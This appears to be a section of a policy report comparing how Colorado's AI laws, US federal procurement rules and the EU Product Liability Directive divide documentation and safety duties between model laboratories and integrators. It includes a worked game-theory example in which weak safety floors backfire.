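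The Act also required developers to warn others about discrimination by their systems. If the integrator found in its own testing that the assistant had discriminated against Spanish speakers, or received a credible report of this from the county, it had 90 days to warn the state attorney general and every other customer it knew of. Customers could therefore have learned from failures at organizations they had never heard of. But an office that decides 400 Spanish applications a week would decide more than 5,000 before the warning was due. The Act would not have required a warning about an error that affected all applicants equally.

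A developer could withhold trade secrets, legally protected information and anything that would create a security risk for it. It did not have to tell the customer that it had withheld something, although a deployer that withheld information from a consumer had to say so. An integrator that received little documentation could not have known whether its supplier had little to disclose or had withheld something important. It might have received none from the laboratory that made the model, because the Act defined developers by the AI systems they made and did not mention models or components. The laboratory could have argued that only the integrator had built a high-risk system.

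### Why Colorado replaced the Act

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 Act despite "reservations", according to the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The Act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Attempts to amend it failed in the 2025 session, and that August a special session postponed it to 30 June 2026. Polis then convened a working group. DCI Consulting's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act* describes the group's draft as a change from governance duties like those in the EU's AI Act to a disclosure model closer to state privacy laws.

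Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the Act in court, and Colorado's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement while the court considered a preliminary injunction and lawmakers considered amendments. In December 2025, President Trump singled out the Act in an executive order directing the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. He argues that laws against algorithmic discrimination threaten American competitiveness and make developers take race and sex into account. In *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), the law firm Skadden says these events were the likely reason for the repeal. Another firm, Goodwin, puts more weight in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) on a general worry about overregulation, which had also led the EU to postpone parts of its own AI Act.

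The replacement had wide support within Colorado. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) records that the American Civil Liberties Union, a disability coalition, and the state's hospital and technology associations spoke for it at a Senate hearing on 5 May 2026. The state chamber of commerce and Consumer Reports were among those who wanted amendments, and the summary lists no witness as opposed. This doesn't show that consumer groups preferred the new text to the old, because nobody was enforcing the old law by then. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. Its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, had also sponsored the 2024 Act, which he described to CBS News (2026) as "pretty aggressive".

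The 2024 Act never took effect, so there is no record of what its paperwork would have cost or how many flaws that paperwork would have exposed.

### What survives from January 2027

The new law, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences decisions in much the same fields, except legal services.

| Subject | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
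| Who receives the documentation | Deployers and other developers | Deployers |
| Uses | Foreseeable uses, known harmful uses | Intended uses, known harmful uses |
| Training data | Types of data, checks on sources and bias | Categories of data, as far as the developer knows them |
| Limitations | Known or reasonably foreseeable | Known |
| Evaluation | How the developer tested the system | Nothing |
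| Impact assessments | Material the deployer needs | Nothing |
| Discrimination found in use | Warning within 90 days | No separate duty |
| Updates | Revised public statement within 90 days | Direct notice to deployers within a reasonable time |
| Withheld information | No duty to mention it | Developer must tell the deployer |

The change from "reasonably foreseeable" to "known" limitations matters most for inherited flaws. A developer that tests its product in Spanish and finds a high error rate must now disclose it, while a competitor that never runs the test has nothing to disclose and may look safer. The old duty to describe evaluations would have exposed the difference, because the competitor's documentation would have shown no Spanish test.

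The new law handles updates better than the old one. Developers must give notice of any new version, change of model parameters or change of default settings that they should know is likely to affect the product's results. They must also announce changes to the product's limitations, so an integrator that learned of the Spanish problem would still have to tell its customers, though without a fixed deadline. An integrator whose product relied on a laboratory's default settings would need similar notice from the laboratory to notify its own customers properly.

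Developers now owe documentation only to deployers, so integrators have lost their own right to it. The maker of a component counts as a developer only if it designed, marketed or contracted the component for such decisions. A laboratory without actual knowledge of the use is exempt. The law also excludes consumer chat systems if nobody markets or configures them for such decisions and the usage policy forbids that use. A laboratory could therefore avoid most of these duties by adding a sentence to its terms, much as a supplier can under part of Article 25 of the EU's AI Act.

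Draft rules would restore part of what integrators lost. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, introduce the "midstream developer", a firm that builds someone else's technology into its own product. Such a firm would have to obtain the upstream developer's documentation and pass it on to its customers. The draft's example is a company that sells applications built on other companies' language models. But the rule tells the integrator to get the documents without telling the laboratory to hand them over to it, so it gives the weaker firm a duty and no new leverage. (The August text also cites the wrong part of the law, the section on deployers' notices to consumers instead of the one on developers' documentation.)

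The draft sets stricter limits on secrecy. A developer that withheld information would have to name its legal grounds. If it relied on a trade secret, it would still have to disclose enough to meet its duty without revealing the secret. For example, the laboratory might keep its test questions private but disclose that its model is weak at reading Spanish-language accounts of irregular income.

In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law also asks whether developers should have to disclose their tests and results, or state that they did no testing. This would largely solve the problem of developers that avoid testing, and would take only a few sentences. It may be hard to adopt because the statute no longer mentions evaluation. The US Chamber of Commerce already objects that several provisions of a revised October draft go beyond the statute (Crenshaw, 2026,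 *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). It also wants businesses to have at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

The October draft kept the January start date, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the deadline in late November. The attorney general has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Only he can enforce the disclosure duties, and he must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation if correction is possible. The legislature's budget for the first fiscal year assumes that enforcement will take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

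Developers also have a financial reason to comply. In a discrimination case, Colorado courts must divide fault between developers and deployers according to what each did wrong, and the law voids contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's misconduct. A developer can still rely on such a term when the customer used the product in a way the developer never intended, but only if it has met its documentation duties.

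Colorado's law will do little for hospitals, because it exempts most health organisations and many of their suppliers, except in employment decisions. It therefore does not replace the federal disclosure rule for clinical prediction software, which ends four days before Colorado's law takes effect.

### What federal agencies must request

A federal agency can require a seller to provide information as a condition of purchase. The White House budget office told agencies how to do this for language models in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), issued on 11 December 2025. The memorandum carries out the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires purchased models to be truthful and politically neutral. It covers models sold alone or built into other software, but excludes national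 security systems. Agencies are only expected to check free open-source models before using them.

Agencies must ask every supplier of a language model for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which often summarises training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way to report bad outputs.

If an agency thinks it needs more information, perhaps because the public will use the product, it can move to an enhanced tier. It can then ask how training affected the accuracy of the model's answers, what system prompts the model receives, and what kinds of output its filters block. It can also request the methods and results of bias tests, and accuracy scores on clear and ambiguous questions. Under the memorandum, comparisons across several languages will sometimes be necessary. These requests must relate to truthfulness or neutrality, and agencies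 should avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where practicable.

The memorandum notes that agencies often buy through resellers and integrators, and that what these firms can supply depends on the "willingness of the actual AI developer to collaborate". It tells agencies to take this into account but gives them no way to compel the developer to cooperate. Agencies can, however, ask a reseller or integrator to disclose its own changes, including fine-tuning, filters and system prompts. On this point an American agency can ask for more than a European integrator is entitled to, because EU rules normally do not require resellers to document light fine-tuning.

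One enhanced request brings the state and federal routes into conflict. Agencies may ask about any modification made to comply with the regulations of a government other than the US federal government, which, read literally, includes Colorado. A laboratory that changed its model to comply with Colorado's law might have to report the change to an administration that has attacked that law, which could make it reluctant to change anything.

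The memorandum directs agencies to identify its requirements as material to payment, so that they can end a contract if a supplier refuses to fix a problem. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies need to amend those contracts only where practicable, and at the latest before they extend them. Only the enhanced tier calls for the methods an agency would need to check a supplier's own results.

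### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs government-wide purchasing contracts, proposed to go further. On 6 March 2026 it published a draft clause for companies that sell AI through its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts from which agencies can order. The first of the draft's six main obligations was to disclose every AI system used to perform a contract (Fox Rothschild, 2026). The draft also covered performance standards and how changes are managed, and it would have overridden the supplier's commercial licence terms, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). An integrator could have used the clause to seek better terms from its model provider.

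Contractors objected strongly. The law firm Sheppard Mullin noted in *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) that GSA had bypassed the normal rulemaking process and left very little time for comments. The clause could apply to subcontractors and "service providers", a term that might cover a laboratory whose model is built into another company's product. GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and postponed the clause.

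On 17 June GSA proposed a narrower version of the clause, limited to safeguarding government data in language models. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several concessions. Contractors would not have to reveal trade secrets in their documentation, and GSA would have to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause. The clause was still only a proposal on 3 August, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' association, filed its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

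The revision may protect applicants' personal data well, which a benefits agency needs. But because it focuses on data, it is poorly suited to finding out whether a model misreads Spanish. M-26-04 remains the more useful federal document for that.

### Two packets for the benefits assistant

The table compares what the county and the federal agency could learn, assuming that Colorado's law treats a county as a deployer. The law covers decisions about public benefits, but it defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado", and a county might dispute that it fits that definition.

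| Question | Colorado, from 2027 | Federal minimum | Federal enhanced tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model suitable for screening benefits? | Intended and known harmful uses | Acceptable use policy | Nothing further |
| What did it learn from? | Categories of training data, if known | Training summary, if a card has one | Training steps that affect accuracy |
| What is it bad at? | Known limitations and risks | Identified risks, if a card lists them | Use of adversarial testing to find bias |
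| How did it do in tests? | Nothing required | Scores, if a card has them | Bias results and methods; accuracy scores, by language where necessary |
| What shapes its replies? | Instructions for use | User guides | System prompts, filters, the integrator's own changes |
| Has it changed? | Notice of important updates | Only if the contract requires it | Only if the contract requires it |

The county's file could be complete and still omit the problem if the laboratory had never tested the model on Spanish. But if the integrator knew about the problem, the file would have to include it, and the county could send Spanish applications straight to a caseworker.

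The federal agency would have a better chance than the county of finding a flaw its supplier had missed. Suppose the enhanced tier produced scores of 92% in English and 88% in Spanish on a set of general questions. If that gap carried over to 10,000 Spanish applications, the assistant would make 400 more errors than it would on 10,000 English ones. The real figure could be much higher or lower, because the test probably wouldn't cover irregular earnings. But the scores would give the agency a reason to check Spanish separately, and the county's packet might not.

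If the integrator later switched to a new model that read Spanish worse, it would have to tell the county about the switch. The agency would have to rely on its contract, because the memorandum only says that agencies should consider requiring updated disclosures when a supplier adds new features or components.

An integrator could also avoid Colorado's duties by redesigning the assistant, because the law excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for human review. If the assistant summarised applications instead of classifying them, the county might receive no documentation, even though a summary that misstated an applicant's income could cause her to lose the same benefit.

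### Whether a large buyer gets more, and who else gains

The minimum documentation that the federal government asks for is weak evidence of its buying power, because leading laboratories already publish usage policies, developer guides and system cards. A small integrator can download most of the same material. The enhanced tier is a better test because it covers system prompts and the methods behind bias results, which small customers rarely receive. But the memorandum sets out only what agencies may request, and there appears to be no published data on how often they have used the enhanced tier or what suppliers have sent them.

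GSA's experience suggests that even the federal government has limited leverage. GSA proposed broad terms, met resistance and narrowed them within four months. Some of its concessions were sensible, since a clause that drove good suppliers away would have left agencies with worse models. *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (Burr & Forman, 2026) notes that the first draft followed the government's public break with Anthropic, so a very large buyer can also fail to reach terms with a leading laboratory.

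Buying through intermediaries weakens the government's position further. Under the March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the contractor is the firm that signs with GSA. If that firm is a small integrator, it makes promises to the government that it can keep only with the laboratory's help. The EU's model clauses for public buyers have the same weakness. GSA could do better by negotiating one set of disclosures directly with each major laboratory and sharing them with every contractor that builds on that laboratory's models.

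Other firms benefit only if the information is used or shared beyond the sale. An integrator that obtains a laboratory's Spanish test results for a federal contract could use them to improve the version it sells to counties, unless a confidentiality clause forbids it. Under the memorandum, GSA's sample transparency terms are also to go into a shared repository. If the public could see the terms, a small firm could copy the questions, but it would have no federal contract to withhold if the laboratory ignored them. In Colorado, developers may announce updates in public release notes, which anyone could read, as long as they also alert each deployer.

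Publishing the suppliers' answers would be the easiest way to spread the benefit, because the suppliers would already have written them. M-26-04 does not require publication, but an agency could ask suppliers to publish every answer that contains no trade secret. Agencies would need to make this a habit before the memorandum expires on 11 December 2027, unless the budget office extends it.

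## A bargaining model of where safety duties should fall

Colorado puts documentation duties on developers, DORA works mainly through duties on banks, and the EU's AI Act divides duties between model providers and the makers of high-risk systems. Economic models can help compare these choices by showing how a duty on one firm changes what the other firm does.

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) treats an AI product as a joint investment. A provider (the paper's "generalist") brings a model to some level of performance, an integrator (its "domain specialist") improves it for a particular use, and the two split the revenue in proportions agreed beforehand. In the paper's illustration, the provider brings performance to 21 and the integrator raises it to 25. Revenue equals performance and the provider's share is 80%, so the provider receives 20 and the integrator 5.

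Even a provider that could dictate the split would sometimes leave the integrator a share, because the integrator invests more when its share is larger. If improvements cost the integrator half as much as they cost the provider, for example, the provider earns most by keeping two-thirds. With many integrators, some improve the model, some sell it as it is, and some stay out of the market.

### The game with a safety rule

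Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, add safety and a regulator. In the simplest version, safety is the only quality that matters, and the game has four steps:

1. The regulator announces minimum safety levels, or floors: $\theta_G$ for the provider's model and $\theta_D$ for the integrator's product. Zero means no rule.
2. The firms agree on the provider's share of revenue, $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1.
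3. The provider raises safety from zero to $\beta_0$.
4. The integrator sees $\beta_0$ and raises safety to its final level, $\beta_1$.

The provider's profit, $U_G$, is its share of the revenue minus the cost of its own safety work:

$$U_G = \delta r \beta_1 - c_0 \beta_0^2$$

The integrator keeps the rest of the revenue and pays only for the safety it adds, so its profit, $U_D$, is

$$U_D = (1-\delta) r \beta_1 - c_1 (\beta_1 - \beta_0)^2$$

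Here $r$ is the revenue that each unit of safety brings in, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ set how expensive safety is for the provider and the integrator. The squares make each further improvement cost more than the last. If either firm walks away from the deal, both get nothing.

Suppose that $r$, $c_0$ and $c_1$ all equal 1, the firms split revenue equally, and there are no rules. The integrator moves last, so the solution starts there. A little more safety earns it 0.5 per unit and costs it $2(\beta_1 - \beta_0)$ per unit. These are equal when it has added 0.25, so it adds 0.25 whatever the provider did. The provider can predict this, so it chooses $\beta_0$ to maximise

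$$0.5(\beta_0 + 0.25) - \beta_0^2$$

The best choice is also 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each firm earns $0.25 - 0.0625 = 0.1875$.

A single company doing both jobs would add 0.5 at each stage, reach a safety level of 1 and earn 0.5, compared with 0.375 for the two firms together. Separate firms invest less because each pays the full cost of its own effort but gets only half the revenue from it.

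The table keeps the equal split and varies the floors. Laufer and colleagues work out the first and last rows, and the others follow from their formulas.

| Floors | Provider's safety level | Final safety | Provider's profit | Integrator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 on the integrator | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 on the integrator | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
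| 0.5 on the provider | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 on the provider, 1 on the integrator | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

### Why a weak floor can lower safety

If a safety floor of 0.49 applies only to the integrator, the provider can do nothing and leave the integrator to meet it alone. The integrator then spends 0.240 and earns 0.245, so it barely stays in business. The provider collects 0.245 without spending anything, more than the 0.188 it earned before, while safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

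A lower floor can do more harm. Doing nothing earns the provider half the floor, so it prefers to do nothing whenever the floor is above 0.375. A floor of 0.38 would therefore cut safety from 0.5 to 0.38, or by almost a quarter. Floors below 0.375 change nothing, and floors of 0.5 or more cannot reduce safety, because they require at least as much as the firms would have reached anyway. A regulator that cannot measure how much safety the firms would reach without a floor doesn't know whether its rule would reduce it.

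Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak floor on the integrator backfires under any split that gives both firms part of the revenue, not just an equal one. They also solve the 0.49 case with the firms choosing a new split to maximise their joint profit. The provider then takes about 88% of the revenue and does half the safety work, the integrator earns nothing, and safety is again 0.49. In a version with three integrators that also invest in performance, a floor on the integrators made two of the three products less safe.

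### Why both firms can gain from floors

Floors of 0.5 on the provider and 1 on the integrator double safety and raise each firm's profit from 0.188 to 0.250. Without a regulator, the firms could promise each other the same investments, but the integrator would gain by breaking its promise. Once the provider has invested 0.5, the integrator earns 0.313 by adding only 0.25, compared with 0.250 by adding the promised 0.5. The broken promise would leave the provider with 0.125, so it would not invest 0.5. The floors serve as a commitment device, making the promises binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some firms ask for regulation.

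A contract could do the same if both firms could measure safety and a court could enforce the promise. In this example, a floor of 1 on the integrator alone would also produce a safety level of 1, but the provider would invest just enough to keep the integrator from leaving, and the integrator would make no profit. The main advantage of adding a floor for the provider is that it divides the cost more fairly. This matters because an integrator that made no profit would abandon the product if it had any profitable alternative.

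### Which assumptions fail

| Assumption in the game | In practice |
|---|---|
| Safety is a single number, and the integrator can only raise it | A product can be safe in English and unsafe in Welsh, and fine-tuning can weaken refusals |
| Safer products earn more | Buyers often cannot judge safety, and some harm falls on other people |
| The firms split revenue by percentage | Providers commonly charge by use |
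| They negotiate the split | Small integrators usually accept standard terms |
| Each knows the other's costs, and the integrator sees the provider's effort | Integrators often cannot tell what the provider tested or fixed |
| The provider invests once | Providers of hosted models keep changing them |
| The regulator can measure safety and enforce the floors | Tests disagree, and regulators have few staff |

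The link between safety and revenue matters most. If safety earned no revenue, neither firm would invest in it without a rule, so no floor could backfire, but the firms would also gain nothing from floors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread out, delayed or hard to trace. Pricing also weakens the link. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes providers as charging for running a model and for fine-tuning it. A provider paid this way benefits from a safer model only if customers use it more or pay more for it.

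Whether a safety floor backfires also depends on how the firms bargain. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice. Each firm bears the cost of its own accidents, and both the firms and the provider can pay for more safety training. Here a floor raises safety if it is strong and has no effect if it is weak.

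Two differences seem to explain the disagreement. In Tsoy's model, firms make up for a provider's low investment even without a rule, so a weak floor gives the provider no new work to pass on to them. They also negotiate fees after the provider has invested, so a provider that leaves them more work gets paid less. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the firms fix the split before the provider invests. A weak floor can therefore backfire, but it doesn't always, and backfiring looks most likely where prices do not respond to the AI model's quality.

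Tsoy still finds that the provider may invest too little, because bargaining gives it only part of the value its investment creates for its customers. Tsoy's model assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks.

### When the integrator cannot see upstream safety

Suppose the integrator must decide how much safety to add without knowing what the provider did, and the regulator penalises only the integrator if the product falls short. Without floors, the example doesn't change, because the integrator adds 0.25 in any case.

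A floor of 0.49 on the integrator does not backfire if the integrator cannot see the provider's safety work. The integrator expects the provider to reach 0.25 and adds 0.25 itself. If the provider secretly did nothing, the integrator would not know to make up the difference. Final safety would be 0.25, and the provider would earn 0.125 instead of 0.188, so it does its part. Documentation duties could weaken this incentive. A laboratory that discloses "not tested in Welsh" tells its customers about the gap but may also leave them to fill it, so a duty to disclose works better alongside a duty to test.

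With a floor of 1, the integrator would withdraw if it couldn't see how much the provider had invested, and there would be no product. It would expect to have to add 0.75, at a cost of 0.5625, for revenue of only 0.5. The provider would be willing to invest more to keep the integrator, but it needs a way to prove that it has done so, such as test results that the integrator can repeat.

Both cases assume that revenue still depends on the product's true safety. If customers can't judge that safety either, the provider earns the same whatever it does and has no reason to invest in safety. A sensible integrator would then assume the worst and either test everything itself or leave.

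The economist Bengt Holmström studied this problem in teams. He showed, as *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) explains, that when partners cannot see each other's effort and divide everything they earn, no division will generally make them all work as hard as they should. In the example, giving both firms enough incentive would require paying each of them all of any extra revenue, or 200% in total. Monitoring or penalties can solve the problem, but both require evidence of what each partner did.

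### Regulating integrators, providers or neither

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, approach the question through law and policy in the EU and the UK. They consider firms that modify a model, for example by fine-tuning it or building software around it to extend what it can do, but not firms that use it unchanged. They focus mainly on severe misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so their conclusions apply less directly to a bad answer about a water bill.

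The first of three options is to regulate integrators directly. An authority could then act against a firm that had removed a model's safeguards, and honest firms would know what to check. But there are a great many integrators. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from more than 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. Small firms would find compliance hardest, and many lack the access they would need to find a model's risks.

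A regulator that acted through providers would deal with fewer and richer companies, some of which already monitor their customers and limit fine-tuning. But it would have no direct power over an integrator that made a model dangerous, and a laboratory could set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the rules forbade the parent to do. Other providers might protect themselves by banning useful modifications or keeping customers' conversations for longer. Many of these controls would not work for models with public weights.

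The third option is to issue voluntary guidance or clarify existing liability law. Guidance is quick, lets governments try out a rule before making it compulsory, and could help integrators press providers for information. Liability law can address harms that no rule anticipated. But firms can ignore guidance, and an injured person may struggle to prove who was careless.

Williams and colleagues recommend combining these approaches. Governments should issue guidance now, and any regulation of providers should require them to consider how customers might modify their models. Authorities should also watch for harm from modified models and regulate integrators only if that proves necessary. Under such regulation, a firm that modified a regulated model would have to register and show that its risks were acceptable if it knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards or had other reasons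 to think the result might be too dangerous.

Their reasons are that providers would remain accountable, the rules would start narrow and spare most small firms, and a test combining specific and general criteria would be hard to evade. Waiting for evidence is reasonable, since they found few verified cases of harm from modified models. Their test also uses more than computing power, unlike the EU's one-third threshold. They cite research in which cheap changes after training often improved a model's performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have.

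A test based on what a firm knows could miss an honest integrator that weakens a model's refusals by accident. Under the proposed guidance, providers would voluntarily warn customers about risky modifications, label versions clearly and recommend tests for modified models. Those steps would help such a firm, but they would do more good as duties, because small integrators have little power to insist on them.

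### Cheapest prevention, knowledge of the use, or both

A principle from the economics of accident law is that the duty should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces it to Steven Shavell. Suppose that improving a model's Welsh would cost the laboratory £300,000, and that 200 firms could each repair their own product for £5,000. The laboratory should do it, because separate repairs would cost £1 million. If only 20 firms needed Welsh, they should make the repairs themselves, at a total cost of £100,000. The software company should stop the water company's assistant from quoting last year's prices, because it can replace the old price list in minutes and the laboratory has never seen that list.

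Others would put the duty on the firm that knows the use. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that general-purpose models make poor targets for regulation because their uses differ so much. A model may produce unsuitable content when writing children's stories, invent facts when drafting legal documents, and introduce security holes when writing code. Rules for the model itself tend to rely on features such as its size or computing power, which predict these harms poorly. Meaningful tests also need a defined task, which only the product supplies. Wang, Selbst and colleagues conclude that regulation should focus on uses and their effects, and consider everything along the chain that could cause or limit a harm.

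That is a good argument for making the software company test its own assistant. It is weaker for flaws that appear in many products, such as poor Welsh or invented facts. The integrator knows what to test because it knows how the model will be used, but it can't tell from the use what was missing from the training data. Hundreds of firms could each pay to discover the same weakness.

The case for shared duties is that prevention often requires work by both firms. The second part of Shavell's principle is that if several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that bears none of its cost will tend to do too little. But when duties are shared, each firm may assume that the other has done the work, so the duties have to be separate and specific. A provider could be required to test its model in every language it advertises and disclose the results, and an integrator could be required to test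 the model on its own customers' questions and report failures to the provider. This seems the best arrangement for most inherited flaws, because each firm would do the tests it can do most cheaply.

### Liability as a reason to share information

Liability can encourage disclosure without a regulator having to specify each document. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 2024), counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. One of its recitals treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers (DataGuidance, *EU*, 2024).

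Suppose a clinic in Ireland uses a transcription product built on a commercial laboratory's speech model. The model adds a made-up sentence to a patient's notes, the doctor misses it, and the patient receives a drug that injures her. If the product is legally defective, its maker is liable even though the flaw came from the model. The laboratory is also liable if its component made the product defective. If both are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either firm, and neither can use a contract to limit what it owes her.

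The integrator may have to pay for flaws it did not create, so it has a reason to ask for test records before it buys. The laboratory has a reason to give specific warnings, because a component maker escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the product maker's instructions. A dated warning that the model invents text during long silences, with advice on removing the silences, would be much better evidence that the integrator's design was at fault than a general warning such as "Transcripts may contain errors."

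If the patient presents a plausible case, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence while protecting trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely.

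These rules could tempt a firm to test less, so that it has fewer damaging records to disclose. The Directive reduces that temptation because a firm that says it didn't know about a defect must prove that nobody could have discovered it, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Colorado's new law, by contrast, covers only "known" limitations.

A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes liable as its manufacturer, unless it proves that the defect is in a part its changes did not affect. An integrator that fine-tuned a model would have trouble proving this without test results for the original model.

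The incentive is limited because the Directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of personal data files. An Irish pensioner who overpaid a bill because of the assistant could not claim the money back under the Directive, nor could a job applicant rejected by a biased tool claim compensation. The Directive also exempts free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so an integrator that built on a volunteer's model might have to bear the whole loss. The EU has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that several members of the European Parliament see gaps in the law after the summer's incidents with AI agents.

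How liability is divided between the provider and the integrator may matter less than whether both firms can assess the risk. In Tsoy's model, moving part of the existing liability from integrators to the provider raises the provider's fees but leaves safety unchanged. That result requires the firms to bargain over both price and safety investment with full knowledge of the risk. In practice the division probably does matter, because an integrator that cannot assess a model's flaws cannot negotiate a discount for them.

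Under the Directive, a firm that has paid the patient can seek a contribution from the other firm, but national law determines how much it recovers. The Directive's ban on excluding liability protects only the injured person, so a laboratory may still try to make the integrator bear the cost by contract. The disclosure rules apply only between the claimant and the firm she sues. If she sues only the integrator, the integrator cannot use those rules to obtain the laboratory's test records, so it would need a right to them in its supply contract.
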